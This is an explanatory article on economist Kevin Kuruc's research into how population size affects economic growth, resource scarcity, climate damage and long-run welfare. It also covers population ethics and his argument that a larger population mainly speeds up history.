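# Kevin Kuruc on population size, economic growth and long-run welfare

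## Who is Kevin Kuruc, and why might more people mean faster growth?

Kevin Kuruc is an economist at Middlebury College in Vermont who studies how the size of the human population affects living standards and welfare over the long run. He and several co-authors have argued that a larger population raises average incomes and that a shrinking one would barely help the climate. In later work, he has questioned whether the faster progress that comes with more people makes any single life better. He now thinks much depends on what eventually ends humanity, and gives advanced AI as one example.

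Kuruc's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2019, then an assistant professorship at the University of Oklahoma until 2023. His papers from this period deal with IMF rescue packages, carbon taxes, the harm meat does to animals and the climate, and what people would pay for a cooler day, estimated from fifty years of Major League Baseball attendance. In 2021 and 2022, Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported his research on the consequences of low fertility. He became a senior research fellow in 2022 at the Population Wellbeing Initiative (PWI), a research group at the University of Texas directed by the economist Dean Spears. Middlebury College's page *Kevin Kuruc* dates his arrival at the college to 2025 and still lists him as a PWI fellow.

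From 2022 he was also an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at Oxford, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. The institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of GPI*, which lists Kuruc as an author of five papers.

In the disclosures to a paper on population and climate by Geruso, Kuruc, Spears and others, Kuruc lists Longview, the Musk Foundation, GPI and the US federal Eunice Kennedy Shriver National Institute of Child Health and Human Development as funders of his work. He says that this paper received no funding and that no funder influenced its findings, but the joint acknowledgements credit the Musk Foundation and the health institute with supporting the research. The Austin Chronicle reported that Elon Musk, who often warns about falling birth rates, gave the university $10 million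 for the initiative through his foundation. The paper uses public data, so other economists can check its results. Funders, if they influence the field at all, are more likely to affect which questions economists study.

### Ideas and the growth equation

Most goods are rival, because one person's use leaves less for others. If one person eats an apple, nobody else can. An idea such as a vaccine formula is non-rival, because people can use it without leaving less of it for others. Geruso and Spears, in an essay drawn from their book on depopulation, point out that two people who swap an apple for an orange still have one piece of fruit each, while two people who swap ideas end up with two ideas each.

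A larger economy has an advantage because ideas are non-rival. If the number of workers and machines doubles while ideas stay the same, output doubles and output per person stays the same. But the larger workforce will probably also come up with new ideas, which everyone can use, so output more than doubles. Eden and Kuruc (2023) trace this argument to Paul Romer, whose 1990 paper started the modern literature and whose work later won a Nobel Prize.

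Economists write the argument as an equation for the growth of productivity:

growth rate of A = α · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is productivity, the output an economy gets per unit of labour and capital. In these models it represents the stock of useful ideas. L is the number of people who might come up with ideas, and α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale. λ (lambda) measures how research output responds to having more researchers at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice the progress. Below 1, progress less than doubles because some of them duplicate each other's work, and above 1, it more than doubles because they gain from collaborating. β (beta) measures how quickly new gains get harder as productivity rises.

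Any β above zero means diminishing returns over time. Some papers write the same model with φ (phi) in place of 1 − β, in which case returns diminish when φ is below one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whose version of the model most of this literature uses, takes his values from case studies by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), β is about 3 if λ is 1, and about 2 if λ is three-quarters. With a β of 3, each doubling of productivity cuts the growth rate that a given number of people can sustain to an eighth, so it would take eight times as many people to keep up the old pace.

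This is a semi-endogenous growth model. People inside the model produce the ideas, but productivity grows at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing. With λ at 1 and β at 3, population growth of 1 percent a year supports productivity growth of a third of a percent a year. If the population is constant, productivity still rises, but more and more slowly.

### What happens if the population shrinks

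A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to hold steady in the long run, a rate demographers call replacement fertility. Geruso and Spears put the average among the 115 richest countries at 1.5. At that rate, each generation is at most three-quarters the size of the one before, and after four generations the number of people born is less than a third of what it was.

World population is still growing, because past high fertility left many young adults who are now having children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability that it will peak within this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The central projection, reported in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, is a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*, 64 countries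 and territories had already passed their peak by 2026.

World population may peak earlier than the UN projects. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author, Norrick, think that world fertility has already fallen to about the replacement rate, which would bring the peak forward to around 2056, at some 9 billion people, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Fertility might recover afterwards, partly because groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, make up a growing share of each generation. But Kuruc and eight co-authors concluded in a 2022 note in *Demography* that parents passing high fertility on to their children is not enough to guarantee long-term population growth.

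Jones found that the growth equation implies growth will fade to nothing if the population never stops shrinking. If a population of eight billion shrinks by 1 percent a year forever, people will live a total of 800 billion more person-years (one person-year is a year lived by one person). That limits the effort people can put into a problem that keeps getting harder, so the progress they make is also finite.

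The ceiling has a formula. If income per person now grows at rate g, the population falls at rate η (eta), and γ (gamma) is λ divided by β, then

final income ÷ today's income = (1 + g / (γη))^(γ/λ)

With g and η both at 1 percent, λ at 1 and β at 3, this comes to about 1.6. The other pair of values gives about 1.9. So living standards would end up 60 to 90 percent above today's and stay there while the population dwindles. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Without diminishing returns (β at zero), income would still level off, but at a higher level, about 2.7 times today's.

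In an extended version, families choose how many children to have without considering the ideas those children will contribute to everyone else, so they have too few. A planner who corrects this early can restore lasting growth, but one who waits too long may not, because a small population adds so little to the existing stock of ideas that raising births for the sake of ideas is no longer worthwhile.

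Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, cites Jones among others for the claim that shrinking populations are likely to be poorer, per head as well as in total. Nobody gets poorer in Jones's model, so there the claim can only mean poorer than a larger population would have been. The economist Sam Kortum, who built one of the early semi-endogenous models, doubted that this difference matters. Picturing the last million people on earth, Kortum (2022) wrote in slides also titled *The End of Economic Growth*, "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us".

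### The case in *After the Spike*

PWI's best-known statement against depopulation is *After the Spike* (2025), a book by Spears and Michael Geruso, also an economist at the University of Texas. The title comes from their projections. According to a 2024 paper on PWI's research list, if fertility stays below replacement, the 400 years or so in which more than two billion people were alive will look like a brief spike on a chart of human history, and four-fifths of all births have already happened.

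Ideas are one part of Geruso and Spears's case. A smaller world might try to make up for having fewer people by putting a larger share of them to work on research, but they point out that half of a one-billion population is 500 million innovators, while a tenth of a ten-billion population is a billion.

Another part is fixed costs, which stay the same however many people benefit. In Kuruc's example, a sea wall costs the same whether 100 million or one billion Americans pay for it. Similarly, doctors specialize in a rare disease only if there are enough patients. Geruso and Spears cite a study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that as the baby boomers reached middle age, a 1 percent increase in the size of a drug market led to 4 percent more new drugs for that market. This is good evidence that companies follow demand, but weaker evidence that a larger world population would get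 more drugs overall, since the companies may have shifted their effort from one age group to another.

Geruso and Spears also hold that "More Good is Better", meaning that a good life is worth having and a future with more good lives is better. This is a moral claim, so no growth model can settle it. Economists and philosophers usually frame the dispute with two rules for ranking outcomes. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 8 in one future, and five billion each have 10 in another. The first future is better on the total view, by 80 billion to 50 billion, while the second is better on the average view, by 10 to 8.

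Both views have awkward consequences. The total view can rank an enormous population of lives barely worth living above a smaller population of excellent ones, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Kuruc and at least twenty others wrote a 2021 statement on how much weight that problem deserves. Spears and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson have shown that one version of the average view can favour an option that goes against the interests of everyone affected. The higher income per person expected from ideas and shared fixed costs supports the case against depopulation on either view. The value of additional good lives supports it on the total view, but on the average view only if those lives raise the average.

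Kuruc worked on the research behind the book's argument but did not write the book itself. With Spears, Geruso and others, he modelled the climate effects of a smaller population and found them small next to the lost productivity. In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024), he and Maya Eden of the University of Zurich weighed the benefit of more new ideas against the scarcity of natural resources and came out in favour of the larger population. He has also become a critic of the ideas argument, arguing that a larger population may only make the same history happen sooner.

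The book's authors accept that raising birth rates would not speed up progress for at least a generation, and that no policy so far has brought a lasting return to replacement fertility.

### Can education replace headcount?

In the growth equation, L is the number of people, so a researcher with twenty years of schooling counts the same as one with ten. This is where the equation is most open to criticism. If what matters is the knowledge people bring to their work, a smaller, better-educated population might produce as many ideas as a larger one.

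*Depopulation Fears Are Overblown*, a blog post from April 2026, makes this argument with numbers from an unnamed "2024 paper from the University of Göttingen". This is very probably "Long-Run Economic Growth Despite Population Decline", a 2024 article in the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* listed in the university's *Publications by Prof. Dr. Holger Strulik*. According to the post, the paper's model replaces the number of researchers with human capital (people's knowledge and skills) and fits twentieth-century American trends in fertility, education and income. When the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year in the model, income per person still grows by nearly 2 percent, about the American average for that century.

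The mechanism is a trade-off in which parents who have fewer children spend more on each child's education. Knowledge per person can keep rising without ever-longer schooling, because a year of study is worth more when there is more to learn. A medical degree, for example, covers more medicine now than it did fifty years ago. To offset a population decline of 0.5 percent a year, knowledge per person has to rise by about 65 percent each century.

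Jones had dealt with an earlier form of the objection in a footnote two years before. There, new human capital depends on human capital per person, h, raised to some power. If the power is below one, h levels off and cannot make up for a falling population, and if it is above one, growth explodes. Steady growth in h requires a power of exactly one, which Jones calls a "knife-edge case". He doubts that sixteen years of schooling per generation could raise human capital exponentially for ever, since every child starts from nothing and studies of individual earnings do not show the returns to education rising from one generation to the next.

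The footnote does not fully answer the Göttingen argument. In Jones's sketch, human capital builds only on itself, whereas in the newer model, as the blog describes it, the growing stock of knowledge makes each year of schooling more valuable. The disagreement is then about whether that feedback is strong enough to more than offset both the falling number of people and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. American history alone is not enough to test this, because both the US and world populations grew throughout the twentieth century.

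A newer challenge comes from data on birth rates and incomes. In *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (NBER, 2026), Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott compared countries between 1950 and 2020. They found that a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 (one birth fewer per 100 people a year) went with GDP per worker about 26 percent higher in 2020. Wages followed the same pattern across 722 local labour markets in the United States. Education does not seem to explain the result, which holds after controlling for it. The researchers suggest instead that scarce labour gives companies a reason to invent and adopt labour-saving technology, and they find more patents for such technology where birth rates were lower.

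This is serious evidence against the common fear that a country with few births must stagnate, but it is a much weaker test of Jones's model, in which the population that matters is that of all the countries producing ideas. South Korea can have very few children and still use inventions from other countries. Comparing countries cannot show what happens when the whole world's population shrinks, because every country in the sample was using ideas from a world whose population was growing.

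## Would more people still raise incomes after resource scarcity and climate damage?

The growth equation leaves out land, minerals and the atmosphere. Thomas Malthus worried in 1798 that a growing population would strain natural resources, and many people today welcome depopulation because they expect it to leave more resources for each person and slow climate change. Kuruc and his co-authors have estimated the size of both effects.

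### The cost of sharing resources

Eden and Kuruc add natural resources to the model, so output depends on productivity, labour, machines and a stock of things people cannot make more of, such as farmland, forests and ores. If people and machines double while the land stays the same, output less than doubles and income per person falls.

How much resource scarcity lowers income per person depends on the share of income that goes to the owners of natural resources. Kuruc explains why in his 2026 chapter for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group. If people were close to starving, they would spend nearly everything they had on food. Shops would bid up the price of crops and farmers would bid up the price of land, so landowners would receive a large share of everyone's income. Where food is plentiful, an extra field adds little of value, and its owner earns little from it. So if resources earn 5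 percent of world income, 1 percent more of them would raise output by about 0.05 percent. A population that is 1 percent smaller has about 1 percent more resources per person, which raises income per person by about 0.05 percent.

The share has been between 2.5 and 7.5 percent worldwide over the last fifty years. In the United States it is now below 1 percent, and Kuruc estimates that a rich country's population would have to shrink by well over a quarter to raise incomes by even 1 percent in this way. The figures leave out city land, which is expensive because people want to be near other people.

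To compare this with the gain from ideas, Eden and Kuruc need the level that productivity reaches in the long run. In the growth equation it never stops rising while the population is constant, so they subtract a small term, δ (delta), for knowledge that people forget or stop using:

growth rate of A = α · L^λ · A^(−β) − δ

Productivity now settles where new ideas only just replace the lost ones. Setting growth to zero gives A = (α · L^λ / δ)^(1/β), so 1 percent more people raise long-run productivity by λ/β percent, whatever the value of δ. If s is the resource share, then

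percentage change in income per person from 1 percent more people = λ/β − s

Bloom and colleagues estimate that λ/β is between 0.2 and 0.5 for the United States, and some newer estimates are higher. Eden and Kuruc compare a value of about 0.3 with a current resource share of about 0.03.

Suppose the world settles at four billion people instead of eight. With s at 0.05, the extra resources per person raise income by 3.5 percent. With λ/β at 0.3, having fewer ideas lowers it by 19 percent. Together, these effects leave people about 16 percent poorer than they would be at eight billion. Even with the values in those ranges least favourable to a larger population, 0.2 for ideas and 0.075 for resources, they are 8 percent poorer.

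This assumes that the share of income going to resource owners stays small. Since 1970 the world's population has doubled and its stock of machines has grown even faster, while the use of land, timber and fresh water has grown much less. If people had struggled to replace these resources with labour and machines, the owners' share should have risen, but it shows no trend. The share would have to rise about tenfold to cancel the gain from ideas.

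However, the share only measures what somebody owns and charges for, so it leaves out benefits such as a wetland cleaning a river. Eden and Kuruc consider these benefits, but they assume that people will draw the same sustainable total from nature whatever the size of the population. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because a larger population would need tighter limits per person and might not keep to them. Eden and Kuruc also do not extend their result to populations far above today's.

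### Why other economists find large losses

Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024) reach a much more pessimistic result in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*. They divide 164 countries into about 237,000 squares and use where people live now to estimate which climates and landscapes support them best. They then project incomes to 2100. In Tanzania, under an extreme warming scenario, the worsening climate lowers income per person by 19 percent and population growth lowers it by 46 percent. In most of the countries facing heavy losses, population growth lowers income more than climate change does.

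Two assumptions explain much of the difference. First, Henderson and colleagues set the resource share at 25 percent, so each doubling of a country's population cuts its income per person by about a fifth once machines have adjusted. They chose that share with poor, agricultural countries in mind and think it is probably too high for rich ones. Second, they assume that technology advances at the same pace regardless of population size, so a larger population brings no gains from additional ideas.

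If 25 percent were right for the whole world, Eden and Kuruc's formula would give 0.3 − 0.25, or only 0.05, and at the low end of the estimates for ideas it would give a negative number. Their result therefore depends heavily on using a worldwide average, which gives rich countries the most weight because they earn most of the income.

The two papers also deal with different populations. Tanzania's farmland has to support Tanzanians, but the ideas they use come from everywhere. If only Tanzania's population grows, its land gets more crowded and the world's stock of ideas hardly changes. If birth rates rise in Europe or East Asia instead, Tanzania's land is no more crowded and its people may eventually have more ideas to use. Henderson and colleagues' work is therefore a strong reason not to apply Eden and Kuruc's average to every country, but a weaker objection to Eden and Kuruc's claim about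 the world as a whole.

### Why fewer births would barely slow warming

A smaller population emits less carbon dioxide if nothing else changes. But birth rates take generations to change the size of a population, and emissions per person are already falling. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, a paper Kuruc co-wrote, start with a formula that combines the two:

future emissions = E0 / (d − g)

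E0 is this year's emissions, d is the rate at which emissions per person fall each year, and g is the population growth rate (in Jones's formula, g is income growth). Each year's emissions are lower than the last by a rate of d − g, so their sum over all future years is finite as long as d is larger than g.

Suppose emissions per person fall by 1.8 percent a year and the population by 0.2 percent, so total emissions fall by about 2 percent a year. Future emissions then come to 1/0.02, or 50 times this year's. Past emissions also come to about 50 times this year's, making the all-time total about 100 times this year's. If the population stops shrinking immediately, future emissions rise to about 55 times this year's. That adds about 10 percent to future emissions but only about 5 percent to the all-time total, which determines warming.

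Stopping the decline at once would take about 12 percent more births. Studies suggest that a payment at birth worth a tenth of a household's yearly income could achieve at most about a third of that increase. Even with 12 percent more births, it would take fifty years for the population to be 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Kuruc makes the same point about the United States, where about three-quarters of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born. If births fell by 10 percent now, the population in 2050 would be only 2.5 percent smaller, and most of the missing people would be children and young adults.

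The result depends on how quickly the world cuts emissions. If emissions per person fell by only 0.8 percent a year, the formula implies that ending the population decline would add about 17 percent to all-time emissions.

### The full climate model

To get more realistic numbers, Budolfson and colleagues use DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In DICE, production causes emissions, which cause warming, which destroys part of economic output. DICE normally assumes that productivity rises by itself. The researchers replace that assumption with the growth equation, setting λ to 1 and β to 3.1. They also separate workers from children and retirees.

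They then compare two futures. In the first, world population follows the United Nations' central projection to 2100 and keeps shrinking afterwards, with fertility settling at 1.66 births per woman. In the second, fertility immediately rises to replacement level in every country now below it, and the population eventually levels off at about 13.5 billion. No policy could achieve this, but it gives an upper limit on how much higher birth rates could affect the climate. The second population is 17 percent larger than the first in 2100 and 90 percent larger in 2200.

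By 2200 the world has warmed by 4.17°C with a shrinking population and 4.25°C with a stable one. Damage in DICE rises roughly with the square of warming, so the extra 0.08°C increases damage by less than 4 percent. If climate damage costs a tenth of output, the increase is less than 0.4 percent of output. But productivity is about 3 percent higher with a stable population by 2100 and more than 10 percent higher by 2200.

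For the first few decades, income per person is lower in the stable population than in the shrinking one, because children need food and schooling long before they work. This reverses after the larger generations grow up, and the share of people of working age ends up about 5 percent higher than in the shrinking population. Budolfson and colleagues do not combine the early losses and later gains into a single figure, since that would mean deciding how much each generation should count.

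Their version of DICE has no fixed resources, so its income gains are somewhat too large. With a resource share of 5 percent, the extra people would lower everyone's income by about 0.8 percent in 2100 and 3 percent in 2200. That would offset roughly a quarter to a third of the productivity gain.

The researchers also ran 192 versions of the model with different climate policies, damage estimates and assumptions about ideas. In all of them, income per person was eventually higher with the larger population. This is good evidence that the result is robust to different climate assumptions, but weaker evidence that it is robust to different economic assumptions, because in every version a larger population or economy produces more ideas.

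In the worst case, emissions stay high through the next century and the gap between the two futures grows to 0.47°C, with warming of 5.89°C in one and 6.36°C in the other. Kuruc gives a lower figure in his 2026 chapter, up to a third of a degree, and says it would probably make no real difference in a world already six degrees warmer. That is hard to accept, because if damage rises with the square of warming, the gap in the paper would increase damage by about 17 percent. The model still shows a long-run gain in income, but only because the additional ideas raise income more than the additional damage lowers it.

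### Two estimates that point the other way

Other economists have concluded that lower fertility would do much more for the climate. Budolfson and colleagues report that Gregory Casey and Oded Galor found in 2017 that lower fertility could cut annual emissions by 35 percent by 2100. The reply is that even if this is correct, the effect on warming may be small, because the world will probably emit far less each year by 2100 than it does now, and 35 percent of a small amount is a small part of everything emitted since the industrial revolution. This reply is convincing if emissions do fall a long way by then, but if they don't, a 35 percent cut would matter much more.

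Peter Kruse-Andersen concluded in 2023 that policies to slow population growth could noticeably reduce the build-up of carbon this century. Budolfson and colleagues object to his population figures. One of his scenarios has just over nine billion people of working age in 2100. The top of the UN's 95 percent range for that year is about 5.8 billion people aged 25 to 64, and people aged 15 to 24 would add perhaps 1.5 billion. This objection is strong, because most of the workers of the next few decades are already alive, which makes population forecasts over that period fairly reliable.

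### Could more people eventually cool the planet?

In the results so far, emissions never fall below zero. If people learn to remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, a larger population might have a cooler planet. Removal is a fixed cost, like a sea wall, so each person's share is smaller in a larger population. Budolfson and colleagues allow removal from 2150, with the same carbon price in the larger-population and smaller-population futures, and the larger economy removes more each year. After about sixty years the two futures are equally warm, and from then on the one with more people is cooler.

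This shows that a larger population need not make the planet permanently warmer, but people alive in the next 180 years would benefit little. The result also depends on governments continuing to pay for carbon removal over many decades.

Kuruc doubts that a shrinking population would be as willing to pay. His chapter argues that such a population would be older, and that older voters worry less about the environment and have less to gain from policies that take decades to work. He calls this part of the argument speculative and gives a counterexample. If a fishery can sustain only a certain catch, a smaller population can have more fish per person, so its voters may accept a limit more easily. Overall, he sees "little environmental justification for preferring a smaller population".

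That goes further than his numbers, which cover warming and the resources people use in production. Budolfson and colleagues say they leave out biodiversity, animals and other kinds of pollution, and Kuruc's chapter has no estimate for these either. Someone who wants fewer people so that more land can stay wild would not find much in either work to change their mind.

### What climate policy owes to people who may never exist

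All these results are about income per person, so they don't count having more people as a benefit in itself. Economists who want to count the people as well have to decide what an additional life is worth. *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation* (Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears 2022) presents a short proof that creating a happy person cannot always be neutral, meaning neither good nor bad. The proof compares a world without Anna, a world where Anna has a good life, and a world where she has a better one. If adding Anna is neutral in both cases, the second and third worlds are each as good as the first, and so as good as each other. But the third is better than the second, since Anna is better off and nobody is worse off.

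The total view and the average view both avoid this contradiction, and Kuruc and colleagues argue that the two views agree on policy more often than one would expect. Both, for example, imply that governments should cut emissions much faster than they are.

The two views differ more on how much to spend. Economists often express the harm from emissions as the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A carbon tax set at this rate makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. Using DICE, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues found that moving from the UN's low population projection to its high one raised the social cost of carbon in 2025 by 85 percent on the total view but by only 5 percent on the average view.

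A tonne of carbon dioxide harms more people when the population is larger, and the total view counts the harm to each of them. On the average view, a loss that is the same for everyone counts the same whether the population is seven billion or fourteen billion. Someone who holds the total view may therefore want both a larger population and a much higher carbon tax.

Scovronick and colleagues also found that slower population growth would reduce the cost of cutting emissions by billions of dollars a year under the total view, with savings coming later under the average view. A smaller population can thus make climate policy cheaper even if it hardly changes the temperature. Whether slower population growth would make the world better overall depended on the ethical view.

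Kuruc and colleagues are more hopeful about agreement on population itself. In their example, wellbeing per person rises every year while the population shrinks. If both start at one unit, and wellbeing grows by 1 percent a year while the population falls by 2 percent, the sum of all future wellbeing is 100 and the average is 2. If the population falls by only 1.5 percent a year, the sum rises to 200 and the average to 3. The average rises because more of the people who ever live are born late, when life is better. This assumes that life keeps improving at the same rate in both cases and that the average covers everyone who ever lives. Scovronick and colleagues instead average within each period, so later births do not raise their average in this way.

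Because the average and total views may disagree about a policy, Kuruc and colleagues recommend testing each policy under both. For a fuller test, they propose a formula with adjustable settings. One setting moves gradually from the average view to the total view, another sets how good a life must be before adding it counts as an improvement, and others give more weight to people who are badly off. If a policy does better than the alternatives under most settings, governments can adopt it without first resolving the philosophical questions. Faster emissions cuts pass this test more easily than any particular carbon tax, because the best tax rate can vary widely between settings.

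## Does faster progress from more people make any life better?

The comparisons so far concern how rich people would be in a given year, such as 2100 or 2200. Kuruc has since argued that such comparisons can mislead, because a larger population also changes how many people live before that year. He made this argument in slides, *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2023), and in a November 2024 draft paper, *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024). He is now substantially revising the paper with the economist Loren Fryxell.

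His simplest example has two levels of technology, low and high, and it takes 100,000 person-years to get from one to the other. A population of 100 gets there in 1,000 years, and a population of 500 gets there in 200. In both cases, people live 100,000 person-years at the low level and all later ones at the high level. If each person lives for one year, the size of the population changes when people are born, but person number 5 is still poor and person number 100,001 is still rich.

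Raising the population in 1300 to speed up growth would have meant more people living in 1300. Kuruc sees "something perverse about stuffing people into technologically immature states" for the sake of progress.

The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not go back and halve the population of every past year, "for the fear of losing Mozart in the process". Kuruc replies that if every birth has the same small chance of producing a Mozart, a population half the size waits twice as long for him, but half as many people are alive in each year of the wait. The expected number of people who live without Mozart's music is therefore the same.

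### Counting person-years instead of years

The same result comes out of the growth equation if λ is 1, so that twice as many people make twice the progress. The growth rate of productivity is then α · L · A^(−β). Multiplying both sides by A^β leaves only α · L on the right, and adding up both sides over time (integrating them) gives

A = (A0^β + β · α · P)^(1/β)

A0 is productivity at the start and P is the number of person-years lived since then. The date and the size of the population matter only through P. This holds for any value of β and any path of population, as long as a constant share of people do research.

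Suppose productivity is growing by 1 percent a year with eight billion people, and β is 3. The formula then implies that doubling productivity takes about 1.87 trillion person-years, which is 233 years for eight billion people and 467 years for four billion. After 233 years, the larger population is about 21 percent more productive than the smaller one. But the person living the 1.87-trillionth person-year has the same technology in either case.

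This explains most of the apparent conflict with Kuruc's earlier work. Eden and Kuruc find that larger populations have higher incomes when compared in the same year. The new paper instead compares people at the same place in the order of history, and finds no difference between the two populations. The rest of the conflict comes from Eden and Kuruc's assumption about lost knowledge, which the formula above leaves out.

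Counting in person-years also changes the picture in Jones's Empty Planet. In the example with λ at 1, the shrinking population lives another 800 billion person-years and ends up about 1.6 times as rich as today. A stable population of eight billion lives its next 800 billion person-years in a century and is just as rich by the end of it. The stable population then continues, while the shrinking one has died out. Kuruc concludes that the difference is whether additional people exist, not how well the others live.

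### When lives overlap

Real lives overlap, so a faster history changes what happens to particular people. Kuruc imagines that 20 billion people will ever live, each for 100 years, and that a life-improving invention takes one trillion person-years. In one history, 10 billion people live in the first century and 10 billion in the next. The invention arrives at year 100, so half of all people never have it and the other half have it all their lives. In the other, all 20 billion live at once. The invention arrives at year 50, and everyone has it for half of their life.

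Both histories contain one trillion person-years without the invention and one trillion with it. But ten billion people are better off in the crowded history than they would have been in the slower one, and ten billion are worse off. So the claim that nobody gains is true if we count person-years, but it is true of people's lives only on average.

More births now would benefit people alive today by bringing more inventions within their lifetimes. People who would otherwise have been born later, into a more advanced world, would be worse off. Someone who gives extra weight to people who already exist could therefore still want a larger population because it would produce more ideas.

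There is also a case based on equality. Suppose a year of life is worth 5 without the invention and 10 with it. In the slower history, half of all people have a lifetime total of 500 and half have 1,000. In the crowded one, everybody has 750. The sum is the same, but an egalitarian would prefer the crowded history. Kuruc accepts this as a new reason to favour population growth, but it is a moral reason, distinct from the usual claim that more ideas make everyone richer.

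### Do larger markets lead to more research per person?

The formula already counts the additional researchers who come with a larger population, so the research that larger markets attract is not necessarily a further advantage. For lives to improve, a larger market would also have to raise the share of people who do research.

Kuruc tests this in a small model in which each person either works for a wage or looks for an idea and sells the patent. A company needs both a patent and workers before it can sell anything. In a larger market a patent is worth more, but so is each worker, and wages rise as fast as the expected reward for research. Nobody has a reason to switch. The result simplifies to

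share of people in research = 1/ε

where ε (epsilon) measures how easily customers replace one product with another. If ε is 5, a fifth of the people look for ideas, whether the population is one million or ten billion.

It also makes no difference if richer societies do more research per person, for example because fewer children are malnourished. Becoming that rich still takes the same number of person-years.

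The model's weakness is that it covers only a single period. In models where patents last for years, a larger share of people work in research when the population is growing, because inventors expect more customers later. Kuruc accepts this but says it doesn't affect a choice between two stable populations of different sizes. By the same logic, though, inventors have less reason to do research during depopulation because they expect their market to shrink, so each person-year would add fewer ideas while the population was falling. The Göttingen argument about education is a reason to expect the opposite, since better-educated children from smaller families might each add more.

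### Duplication and collaboration

The tie between the two populations also depends on λ being exactly 1. Suppose again that 100 people need 100,000 person-years to reach the high level of technology. If λ is 0.75, the growth equation implies that 500 people need about 150,000, because they duplicate some of each other's work. They still reach it sooner, after about 300 years instead of 1,000, but 50,000 more person-years pass at the low level. If λ is 1.25, the 500 people need only about 67,000 person-years, because collaboration helps.

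So when λ is below 1, a larger population makes each life worse, at least as far as ideas are concerned. Most economists who estimate these models use values below 1. Kuruc takes 0.75 from Jones and from Bloom and colleagues. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, uses 0.2, based on meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira. At 0.2, the 500 people would need about 360,000 person-years.

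These estimates may not apply to whole populations. Kuruc points out that diminishing returns to research within one company do not show that a larger world would have them. Nor do diminishing returns in a country that moves more of its existing workers into research. The newcomers may be less suited to the work than the people already doing it, whereas a population twice the size has twice as many people with a talent for it. He knows of no strong evidence on whether duplication or collaboration matters more at today's population.

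In his slides, Kuruc defends a λ of 1 by taking the alternatives to extremes. If λ were always below 1, people would discover the most by living one at a time, and if it were always above 1, by all living in the same year. He finds neither plausible, so he assumes that the effects of collaboration and duplication cancel out. This is a reasonable starting point, but it does not show that λ is close to 1 now. He suggests in the later paper that collaboration may matter more in small populations and duplication in large ones, in which case λ could well be below 1 in a world of eight billion people.

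### When people lose knowledge

Knowledge loss, the δ that Eden and Kuruc subtract each year, favours larger populations. In the simplest version, with λ at 1 and β at zero, productivity is

A = A0 · e^(α·P) · e^(−δ·t)

Here t is the number of years that have passed. The middle term depends only on person-years, as before, but the last term shrinks with time. If people lose 0.1 percent of their knowledge a year, productivity is 82 percent of what it would have been without the loss after 200 years, and 37 percent after 1,000 years. The 500 people reach their 100,000th person-year after 200 years, while the 100 people take 1,000 years, so the larger group has forgotten much less when it reaches that point.

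Kuruc considers this the only adjustment that makes the original argument work for its original reason, since people benefit from living close in time to those whose ideas they use. The effect would be stronger if a busier economy kept more ideas in use.

He then combines knowledge loss with a λ of 0.75, which have opposite effects. Faster population growth lowers the productivity available at each place in history if the loss is 0.1 percent a year, but raises it if the loss is 0.3 percent. He thinks a higher rate is unlikely because it would cancel half of all productivity growth. Economists have hardly studied knowledge loss, and nobody can currently say whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.3 percent. Kuruc therefore concludes that ideas alone give no clear reason to expect better or worse lives in a larger population.

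The equations show why the sign changes in this range. With β at zero and a constant population, adding a few people helps if the loss δ is larger than (1 − λ) times the growth from new ideas. If λ is 0.75 and new ideas add 1 percent a year, the threshold is 0.25 percent. If λ were 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8 percent, and almost any plausible loss would be too small for adding people to help.

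But β is probably well above zero, which makes Kuruc's conclusion less evenly balanced than it looks. When β is above zero, new ideas add less growth as productivity rises, while people keep losing knowledge at the same rate, so the loss eventually crosses the dividing line.

In an example with β at 3, λ at 0.75 and a loss of only 0.1 percent a year, two stable populations of eight billion and four billion start with the same technology. New ideas add 1 percent a year in the larger population at first. For the first 530 billion person-years (about 66 years at eight billion), people are better off in the smaller population, by less than 1 percent. After that they are better off in the larger one, by about 4 percent after 1.6 trillion person-years and 19 percent in the very long run.

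The two papers meet at the point where productivity settles, which is the one Eden and Kuruc study. There, people in the larger population are better off both in each year and over each life. Productivity would not settle without knowledge loss, so whether the ideas argument works in the very long run depends on the rate of that loss, which economists usually round to zero.

### What happens by the year and what happens by the life

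Kuruc presented an earlier version, *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2024), in June 2024 as the first paper at NBER's workshop *Fertility and Declining Population Growth in High-Income Countries* (2024). David Weil, one of Henderson's co-authors on crowding and climate, discussed it. The November draft adds the model of research and markets and a formal test of knowledge loss, which the earlier version mentioned only briefly.

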